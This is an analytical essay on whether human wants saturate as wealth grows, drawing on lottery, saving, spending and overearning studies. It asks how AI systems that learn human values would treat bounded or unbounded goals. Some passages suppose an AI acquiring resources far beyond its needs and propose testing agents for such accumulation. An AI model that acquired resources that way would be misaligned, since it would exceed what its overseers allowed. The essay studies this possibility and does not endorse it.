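Another reason the working week did not shrink as Keynes expected, Friedman suggests, is that the income of a typical American family grew much more slowly than output per head. If most people did not receive the gains from growth, they had no reason to work less. This may explain the hours of ordinary workers, but it cannot explain those of high earners, who did receive the gains. Bick and colleagues found that people with higher wages work fewer hours in most countries, but that in the richest countries hours are flat or, as in the United States, rise with the wage. Historical studies suggest that well-paid Americans used to work the same hours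 as others, or fewer.

Comparing surgeons with cleaners can't separate the effect of being rich from the traits that helped someone get rich. People who enjoy work, or who badly want money, are more likely to end up in well-paid jobs, and those jobs are often more interesting. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that affluence satisfies people than it first appears.

Lottery prizes isolate the income effect, because a prize makes the winner richer without changing the wage. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish players of working age through official records. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced a winner's yearly earnings by 5.5 per cent and the working week by 1.3 hours. It led only about 2 winners in 100 to stop working. These effects appeared almost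 at once and lasted more than ten years.

Such a prize increased the average winner's lifetime resources by about 21 per cent. Over the rest of their working lives, winners gave up roughly 9 kronor of take-home pay for every 100 they had won, so they used more than nine tenths of the money for something other than working less. Cesarini and colleagues found little evidence that larger prizes reduced earnings disproportionately, as they would if winners stopped earning once they had enough. But only about 1,500 prizes reached a million kronor, and few were large enough to replace a lifetime's pay. The study is good evidence about people who become somewhat richer, but it provides little evidence about people who could buy anything they liked.

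### What people buy

Even if people keep earning, they may run out of uses for particular goods. Economists study this with Engel curves, which relate a household's spending on one good to its income. The curves are named after the statistician Ernst Engel, who observed in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. When spending on a good rises more slowly than income, its share of the budget shrinks. Where the curve goes flat, demand for the good is saturated, and richer households spend no more on it.

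The table compares US Bureau of Labor Statistics budget survey figures for 1901, when the survey mostly covered working families in towns, with those for all households in 2023. The amounts per person are in 2023 dollars and are approximate, because price records before 1913 are poor.

| | 1901 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Food, share of spending | 42.5% | 12.9% |
| Clothing | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Housing | 23.3% | 32.9% |
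| Everything else | 20.2% | 51.6% |
| Total spending per person | $5,800 | $31,000 |
| Food spending per person | $2,500 | $4,000 |

Total spending per person rose more than fivefold, while spending on food rose by about 60 per cent. If food had kept its share of the budget, each person would now spend about $13,000 a year on it. The amount people eat rose by less than 60 per cent, because much of the extra money went on restaurant meals and on better or more convenient food.

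Spending on everything except food rose about eightfold. In 2023, households spent 17 per cent of their budgets on transport, mostly cars and fuel, more than they spent on food. Hardly anyone owned a car in 1901. The smaller share for clothing is weaker evidence of saturation, because clothes became much cheaper relative to other things and people may own far more of them than their great-grandparents did. "Everything else" also includes pension contributions, which are closer to saving than to consumption.

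The economists Masanao Aoki and Hiroshi Yoshikawa built a theory of growth on this pattern in 2002. In their model, demand for each new product rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Without new products, an economy would therefore stop growing for lack of demand, even if it could produce more. Suppose a person buys 50 products and already spends the most they ever will on each, $1,000 a year. For their total spending to grow by 2 per cent a year, one new product has to appear in the first year. About 35 years later, when the person buys 100 products, two have to appear each year. Steady growth therefore requires new products to appear at an increasing rate, unless each one attracts more spending than the old ones did.

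Alessio Moneta and Andreas Chai used several decades of British household surveys to examine whether real Engel curves behave this way. In 2014 they reported that some of the curves flatten among richer households, as the theory requires, but that the curves also move over time. A household may seem to have reached saturation in one decade and then spend more on the same kind of good in the next, perhaps because manufacturers have improved it. The flat part of an Engel curve therefore shows how much people want of the versions now on sale, and is a poor guide to how much they will ever want.

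Total spending can keep rising even as demand for older goods levels off, because people buy new goods. But spending does not measure benefit. A household will buy a new product that matters much less to it than the last one if nothing better is available, so Trammell's question of whether new products add as much utility as old ones remains open.

### Why the rich save

People who run short of things to buy can also save their money. In 2004, the economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes used three American surveys to find out whether the rich save a larger share of their income. A single year's income can be misleading, because people tend to save some of the extra money from an unusually good year. The economists therefore grouped households by estimated lifetime income, based on such things as education and earnings in other years. Saving rose from less than 5 per cent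 of income in the bottom fifth to more than 40 per cent among the top 5 per cent.

Consumption rises with income, but more slowly. If one household saves 5 per cent and another with ten times the income saves 40 per cent, the richer household spends about six times as much.

Americans save a smaller share of their income than they did in the early 1970s, although real income per person has more than doubled since then. Official figures put personal saving at about 5 per cent of disposable income in 2025, less than half the earlier rate. If people saved more because they had nearly satisfied their wish to consume, the national saving rate should have risen as the country got richer. Easier credit and rising house prices probably explain part of the fall. But the fall also suggests that how much people save depends partly on how rich they are compared with others, and that no fixed level of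 consumption is enough.

Dynan and her colleagues found no sign that rich people run down their wealth faster than others in old age, as they should if they save in order to spend the money later. Christopher Carroll argued in 2000 that the very richest hold more wealth than any plan for future consumption, by them or their heirs, could explain. He proposed that people also value unspent wealth, either for itself or because it brings power or status.

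In Carroll's model, an extra dollar of wealth loses value more slowly than an extra dollar of consumption. If, for illustration, η is 2 for consumption and 1 for wealth, people who divide their money sensibly will hold wealth in proportion to the square of their consumption. If someone who spends $100,000 a year wants to hold $1 million, someone who spends $1 million a year will want to hold $100 million. In this example, only the satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, so a person can be close to satisfied as a consumer and still gain from every doubling of their fortune.

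Several kinds of evidence help to separate the possible motives:

- **Precaution.** Old people may keep money in case they live long or need years of nursing care. This can explain why a household with $500,000 spends little of it. It can't explain why someone keeps $500 million, since no nursing home costs that much.
- **Bequests.** If people save mainly for their children, those without children should run down their wealth faster. Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired Americans with children did not run theirs down any more slowly than those without. The childless may want to leave money to relatives or charities, however, so this is evidence against saving for children in particular.
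- **Holding on to wealth.** Wojciech Kopczuk studied American estate tax returns in 2007. People who had been terminally ill for months or years left taxable estates 15 to 20 per cent smaller than people who died suddenly, mostly because they had arranged their affairs to reduce the tax. They cared who got the money, but had put off giving it away until they knew they were dying.
- **Power.** Company founders often keep special shares that carry extra votes but no larger share of the profits. A person who wanted only a large fortune would have little reason to insist on them. Control can also help a founder make more money, so the two motives are hard to separate completely.

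Kopczuk's result is the most useful of these because it concerns rich people and compares what they did when death was near with what they did when it was not. It fits Carroll's view that people value having wealth as well as using it. It can't show whether they enjoy the wealth itself, the power it brings or the standing it gives them among other rich people. Carroll noted that these motives have the same effect on how much people accumulate.

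A fortune can grow without its owner trying to increase it, so its growth is weaker evidence of a growing desire for wealth than it looks. In 2019, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues used Norwegian tax records to compare saving across levels of wealth. When they left out gains in asset prices, richer households saved about the same share of their income as poorer ones. When they counted those gains, the rich saved much more, because they owned shares and other assets that had gone up in value and did not sell them. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $2 billion may have done nothing to seek the second billion. The Norwegian study compared people by wealth and the American study ranked them by income, so the two do not directly conflict.

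### Earning more than one can use

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) defines overearning as giving up leisure to earn beyond one's needs. This is nearly impossible to show in ordinary life, because people may be saving for retirement, an emergency or their heirs. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues tried to remove all these reasons in the laboratory, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*.

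The experiment worked as follows:

1. For five minutes, participants listened to pleasant music. They could interrupt it with a harsh noise, and a set number of noises earned them a chocolate. The blog Chuniversiteit gives the rates as 20 noises for each chocolate in one group and 120 in the other.
2. For another five minutes, they could eat what they had earned.
3. They had to leave any uneaten chocolates behind. They knew this from the start, and their only instruction was to make themselves as happy as possible.

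People in the group that earned chocolates at the higher rate expected to eat 3.75 on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Each chocolate required listening to 20 noises, so they listened to about 215 noises, about 130 of them for chocolates they didn't eat.

Another experiment counts against the explanation that participants enjoyed pressing the key or wanted something to do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, some participants learned after earning 12 chocolates that they could earn no more, though they could still listen to the noise. They listened to less noise than people without a limit and reported being happier. A limit on earnings could make people happier only if they would otherwise have worked more than was good for them.

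Hsee and colleagues call the cause "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until one feels tired rather than until one has enough. An earlier experiment by Hsee and others, summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, suggests how this can happen. Students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. When the researchers added points that could only be used to buy the ice cream, and the longer task earned more of them, many more students chose the longer task. They pursued the points, which were a medium of exchange like money, and paid less attention to what the points were for.

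The chocolate experiment is good evidence that people can keep seeking more of something after they have as much as they want, because the participants had stated beforehand how much they wanted. It does not show how common this is outside the laboratory. The participants lost only a few minutes of music, and people might notice the mistake if they were losing years. Some may have earned extra chocolates in case they got hungrier than expected, though that would hardly justify earning almost three times as many as they wanted.

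Money also differs from chocolate because its owner can save it for later. A banker who keeps working after earning more than they need can always think of a future use for the money, and may be right. This makes overearning harder to detect in real careers, and probably easier to continue, because the banker never sees the surplus go to waste.

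## Would values learned from people be bounded in resources?

Today's fortunes are small beside the resources people might one day control, so nobody can yet observe what someone would do with a million times a modern income. How people would use such wealth could matter a great deal if AI makes it possible. Developers train AI systems on what people write, choose and approve of, and a system that acted on the values it had learned might try to acquire as many resources as it needed to satisfy them.

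The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls values resource-satiable if a small share of the available resources can almost fully meet them. Someone who wants a long and healthy life among friends probably has such values. Values that aren't resource-satiable are insatiable. The simplest of these are linear in resources, which means that twice the resources are always twice as good. An example is wanting as many happy people as possible to exist.

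Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider how AI far beyond human abilities could enable growth outward, as self-replicating spacecraft settle space, or inward, through better health, longer lives and richer experiences. They want life from Earth to reach its full potential eventually, but they also want progress to come soon enough for people alive today to benefit. They note that the balance between these aims depends on a person's values. Someone with satiable values has more reason to care about when growth happens, while someone with linear values has more reason to care about how far it finally goes.

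Whether values are satiable also depends on how much there is to share. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate, the philosopher William MacAskill put the number of stars that people could affect at about 10²². The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain a person would get from a small share of the total if resources grew to 10²² times their present level.

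| Curve | From a millionth of the total | From 1% of the total | Ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | yes |
| η = 1.1 | 98% | 99.6% | yes |
| η = 1 | 73% | 91% | no |
| η = 0.5 | 0.1% | 10% | no |
| Linear | 0.0001% | 1% | no |

The logarithmic curve (η = 1) has no ceiling, but a person with that curve gets 91 per cent of the possible gain from 1 per cent of the resources. Even at η = 0.9, the figure is 63 per cent. We can't tell from surveys whether η is slightly above or below 1, but this matters less for dividing up resources than whether people have any want that is close to linear.

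### How a weak want can absorb a fortune

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine an argument that great wealth would make people more altruistic. Most people want things for themselves and also care somewhat about others. As spending rises, the value of spending more on oneself usually falls quickly, while the value of helping others falls slowly or not at all. People who became millions of times richer would therefore reach a point where another dollar did more to satisfy their altruistic wants than their self-interested ones, and would spend nearly all the rest on others.

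A small model shows how this works. Let x be what a person spends on their own consumption, y what they spend on a linear want, and W their total resources, all in multiples of today's income. The number ε (epsilon) is the strength of the linear want. The person chooses x and y to maximise:

satisfaction = ln x + εy, where x + y = W

1. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/x, which shrinks as x grows. One more unit of y always adds ε.
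2. As long as x is below 1/ε, consumption adds more, so the person spends everything on it.
3. At x = 1/ε the two are equal, and every further unit goes to the linear want.

With ε = 0.001, consumption stops growing at 1,000 times today's income.

| Total resources | Own consumption | Linear want | Share for the linear want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
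| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

At today's income, this person gets a thousand times as much from an extra dollar of consumption as from a dollar spent on the linear want, so they spend nothing on the linear want. An AI system that learned from their purchases would find no evidence of this want, even though they would one day spend 99.9 per cent of their money on it.

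However weak the linear want is, it takes almost all of a person's spending if their wealth grows enough. If ε is one in a million, a person with a million times today's income still spends everything on themselves, and the linear want reaches 99.9 per cent of spending only at a billion times. The shift comes sooner if the value of extra consumption falls faster. With ε = 0.001, consumption stops growing at about 73 times today's income if η is 1.61, about 240 times if η is 1.26, and a million times if η is 0.5.

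The argument holds only if extra spending on one want loses value more slowly than extra spending on the other. If satisfaction were ln x + ε ln y, the person would spend the same 0.1 per cent on y at every level of wealth. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people today behave roughly like this. Those who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income.

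Such fixed shares could arise if each person's choices were a bargain between a selfish part of the mind and a part concerned with shared goods, and both parts valued money in the same way. If the selfish part instead had a curve of ln(1 + x) and the other part's curve were linear, an equal bargain would give the linear want about 55 per cent of today's income and 92 per cent of an income a million times larger. Spending would still shift towards the linear want as wealth grew, but much less abruptly than in the table.

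### The want that lasts may be selfish

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources would go to the wants with the most slowly diminishing returns, but point out that these need not be altruistic. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake or build endless shrines to themselves. Positional wants can also keep growing, as when rivals compete to own the largest number of galaxy-sized works of art.

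If a person has several linear wants, only the strongest of them gets any resources in the model, however small the difference in strength. If ε is 0.0010 for the welfare of strangers and 0.0011 for making copies of oneself, the strangers get nothing at any level of wealth. A system that misjudged either number by a tenth could spend almost all the resources on the wrong want.

Altruists should still be overrepresented among people with linear wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common in that group as in the general population. But they also expect more people to develop non-altruistic linear wants as they become very rich.

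Billionaires' giving is a rough test of the altruistic version of the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A real return of 5 per cent would give them $800 billion a year without touching the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not significantly raise the share that people spend on altruism.

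The 6 per cent is a rough figure. According to the notes in Forethought's *better futures*, which includes this essay, people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. The estimate for billionaires assumes that they give the same proportion of their assets as the rest of the group, so it can't show whether giving rises as a fortune grows from $50 million to $5 billion.

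According to the same notes, giving may account for 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend, because they save most of their returns. If so, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year in total and save at least $550 billion. They may later give the savings to charity or leave them to heirs. Holding the money may also already satisfy a want that fades slowly, since Carroll suggested that the very rich value wealth for itself or for the power it brings. In that case, the general argument is right about billionaires, but their money goes mainly to this want rather than to altruism.

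The model also shows why, even if the 6 per cent figure were exact, we could infer little from it about giving at much greater wealth. There are just over 3,000 billionaires, and their average notional return is about $260 million a year, some 5,000 times an income of $50,000. If they consumed everything they did not give away, an ε of about 0.0002 would lead them to give 6 per cent. With the same ε, a person with a million times the $50,000 income would give 99.5 per cent. But someone who gives 6 per cent out of habit or for reputation might give 6 per cent at any level of wealth.

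### Is one solar system enough?

The opposing view is that ordinary human values would be nearly satisfied long before people used up the resources of the stars. In the 2025 symposium, forum user OscarD asked how much depends on whether value is linear in resources, and MacAskill replied by describing a future he called "Common-sense Eutopia". There, a very large population has very high well-being, and people can do almost anything they want as long as they don't harm others. War is over and Earth is a natural paradise. But society never leaves the solar system, and it ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase.

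If value is linear in resources, this future captures less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, because civilisation could have been more than 10²² times as big. MacAskill said this conflicted with his common-sense moral intuitions. He also considered a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a future like this one but 20 times the size. Someone with linear values should take the gamble, because its expected value is twice that of getting this future for certain. Taking it seemed wrong to MacAskill.

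The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked why the shape of the curve should matter, since value could approach a ceiling that was still very high. MacAskill answered that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which also puts the ceiling low by cosmic standards. On that view, he thought, Common-sense Eutopia would be more than 50 per cent of the way from zero to the upper bound. If so, all the other stars together could add less value than the solar system had already provided. A 10 per cent chance of the best possible future would also be worth less than a fifth as much as the certainty of Common-sense Eutopia.

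MacAskill's figure applies only if there is an upper bound, and he did not commit to one. He said that views on which value diminishes are "also really problematic" and that he had no positive view he was excited about. Mogensen mentioned another reason to accept an upper bound. The standard axioms for choice under risk require one if they are to cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. But any finite bound would meet that requirement, so the argument does not support the idea that one solar system is nearly enough.

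Another participant, Lukas Gloor, supported the modest view. He thought many people's life goals don't require especially large resources, so Common-sense Eutopia would do well at giving existing people what they want for themselves and their loved ones. This fits the survey in which most people chose $10 million or less for their ideal life. His argument applies less to people who care how many others get to live.

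Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, objected that it would be strange if a trillion people were a great thing and any more added nothing. MacAskill himself noted that even one person's well-being might become linear in resources if technology could extend life indefinitely and each happy year counted equally. Another Forethought essay proposes that total achievable value has an upper bound, and a reader asks in a comment why the curve should have a hard ceiling instead of being logarithmic. The difference is modest when dividing resources, since someone with a logarithmic view also gets most of the value they can from a small share. It matters more for gambles with very large prizes.

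However, intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable. Few people can imagine the difference between a million inhabited stars and 10²² of them. If both feel enormous, a person will seem to have a ceiling even if they would value the extra lives on reflection. People can also make the opposite mistake and imagine a bleak future when they hear "a tiny fraction of the best possible future". As a participant in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out, a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value need not be barren.

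### What would a system learn from?

A system that learned from survey answers would probably model the typical person as having satiable wants. In studies by Bain and Bongiorno and by Hornsey and colleagues, most people described fairly modest ideals, though they didn't have to give anything up by doing so.

People's behaviour suggests larger wants. A system that measured wants by earnings would estimate that participants in the overearning experiment wanted far more chocolates than they ate. Someone who watched the very rich might likewise infer that they value every doubling of their fortunes, although some of their behaviour may come from habit, caution or a wish to stay ahead of other rich people. To avoid copying such motives, a system would need more than behaviour to distinguish what people want from what they merely do.

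Surveys and behavioural data also cover only a narrow range of wealth, so two systems could fit all the data equally well and still make different predictions about what a person with a million times today's income would want. Those predictions would depend on assumptions that the systems' designers had made, perhaps without noticing.

A third possibility is to ask what people would want after much more thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers might make people much more likely to adopt linear values. Forethought's work on moral public goods gives two reasons to expect this:

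- **Independence from distant lives.** Suppose the value of helping people here should not depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy or lived in the distant past. Under some standard technical conditions, only views that are linear in the number of people satisfy this.
- **A small part of a large whole.** Even a curve that flattens is nearly straight over a short stretch. If value rises with the logarithm of all the good in the universe, and the universe already contains a million units, adding 1,000 units is worth about 999.5 times as much as adding one.

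Both arguments are about the value of the world as a whole, and neither gives a person a reason to want more food or a bigger house. The second also holds only if the universe contains far more good than anyone can affect, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Reflection may not lead people to the same values either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people who start from the same spot and walk in slightly different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People may also reject the results of reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that countless years of ethical thought would convince them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would regard their idealised self as an alien creature. A system that acted on reflective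 values could therefore pursue enormous resources for people who have never wanted them.

### Whose wants would set the total?

Even if a system knew exactly what each person wanted, it would have to combine their wants, and the result would depend on whether it used the median or the average. In the lottery survey, the median answer was modest in most places. But even in China, where the smallest share of people chose the top prize, those answers alone bring the average to $8 billion. A system that used the median would treat people as satiable, while one that used the average would mostly serve the few who asked for the maximum.

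In a model of two people, both start with one unit of resources, and there are now a million units to divide. One person has satiable values and gets a utility of x/(1 + x) from x units, which rises toward a ceiling of 1. The other has linear values. The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that chooses the division with the largest product of the two people's gains, measured here from having nothing. The table compares this rule with an equal split and with maximising the sum of the two utilities, assuming an extra unit is worth the same to both people at the start.

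| Rule | Units for the satiable person | Satiable person's satisfaction | Linear person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500,000 | 99.9998% | 50% |
| Nash bargaining | 999 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Largest sum | 1 | 50% | 99.9999% |

Under Nash's rule, the satiable person gives up nearly all of an equal share and hardly notices the loss, so both people get almost everything they want. Maximising the sum of their utilities leaves the satiable person with only what they started with, because every further unit is worth more to the other person. That result depends on how we compare the two utility scales, and, as Hammitt argues, observing behaviour cannot establish this comparison.

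Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar bargain in which people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. They argue that a small fraction of all resources could bring about a near-best future according to many satiable views, and that people should aim to provide it. Two people with linear values have less to gain from a bargain. If one wants only bliss and the other only wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. If no such combination works well, each gets about half of what they want.

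The timing of a bargain therefore matters. Most people may have both kinds of want, as in the spending model. If they bargained today, many could get most of what they want from goods whose added value falls quickly as a person gets more of them. Once they were rich enough to have those goods already, only their linear wants would remain, and these are much harder to satisfy for everyone at once.

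People with satiable values might also choose to hold few resources. Forethought expects them to avoid risky strategies with high returns and to trade most of what they own for something safer. For example, they might accept a smaller but guaranteed amount near Earth and leave distant galaxies, which aliens may already occupy, to people with linear values. Most resources could then serve the few people with linear values, even if nearly everyone else had modest wants.

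How people combine their wants can also change what they spend resources on. Forethought gives an example of 10 billion people with $10,000 each. Each person gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basic goods, 0.025 units for every dollar spent on simulations of themselves, and 0.000000000005 units for every dollar that anyone spends on a good that everybody values, such as flourishing new civilisations. Acting alone, each person spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on simulations. If they all agree to match each other's spending on the shared good, each dollar a person gives results in $10 billion of spending on it, which is worth 0.05 units to that person. Each person then spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on the shared good.

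Everyone in this example has insatiable values both before and after the agreement, so cooperation does not reduce the resources they want. But it allows almost the whole budget to go to a shared concern that is five billion times weaker than a selfish one. The agreement would be hard to maintain, since each person would do best by continuing to buy simulations while everyone else paid for the shared good. Forethought therefore sees voter-approved taxes as the most promising method.

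A system might also be unsure whether bounded or unbounded values are correct. Forethought's *Better Futures* compares two options. The cautious one gives a 5 per cent chance of the best kind of future, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. To weigh the views against each other, the system has to put them on a common scale. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is set equal for every view, the cautious option is far better. If the views are scaled so that their values vary equally, the cautious option is only slightly better. A method that compares views in pairs strongly favours the ambitious option.

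Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should usually count for more in such comparisons, at least among outcomes better than extinction. It also mentions the counterargument that someone with unbounded values should most want influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in this one, so a fair compromise might give them little influence here. The methods give such different results that a system could learn everyone's values correctly and still have no settled answer about how many resources to acquire.

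### What do language models prefer?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences that language models express by asking them to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes described in text, then fitting utilities to their choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

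Mazeika and colleagues compared different amounts of a good, such as lives saved in a particular country, by fitting curves that rise with the logarithm of the amount. On such a curve, saving 2,000 lives instead of 1,000 adds only as much value as saving two instead of one. If the curves are accurate, the models' stated preferences were far from linear even about lives, where linear values seem most natural. But the researchers chose the logarithmic shape before fitting it, and a good fit over the amounts they tested can't rule out that, at much larger amounts, value reaches a ceiling or a weak linear want dominates.

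The models also had to pick one of two outcomes, and a forced choice may show a preference that a model would not act on. These measurements do not reach the scale where satiation matters. Nobody can offer a model real control of a galaxy, and its answer to an imaginary offer may only reflect what people have written about such things.

Tests of models' attitudes to risk are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model prefers a guaranteed $45 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. For a person with $50,000, the diminishing value of extra money could explain that choice only if η were about 200, so ordinary caution is a better explanation. A language model has no wealth, so researchers cannot tell which part of the utility curve its answer corresponds to.

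A more useful test would resemble the chocolate experiment. Researchers could give an AI agent a task that needs a known amount of computing time, let it earn more time through tedious extra work, and tell it that unused time will expire. An agent that kept earning long after it had enough to finish would have learned to accumulate, whatever it said about its ideal amount.
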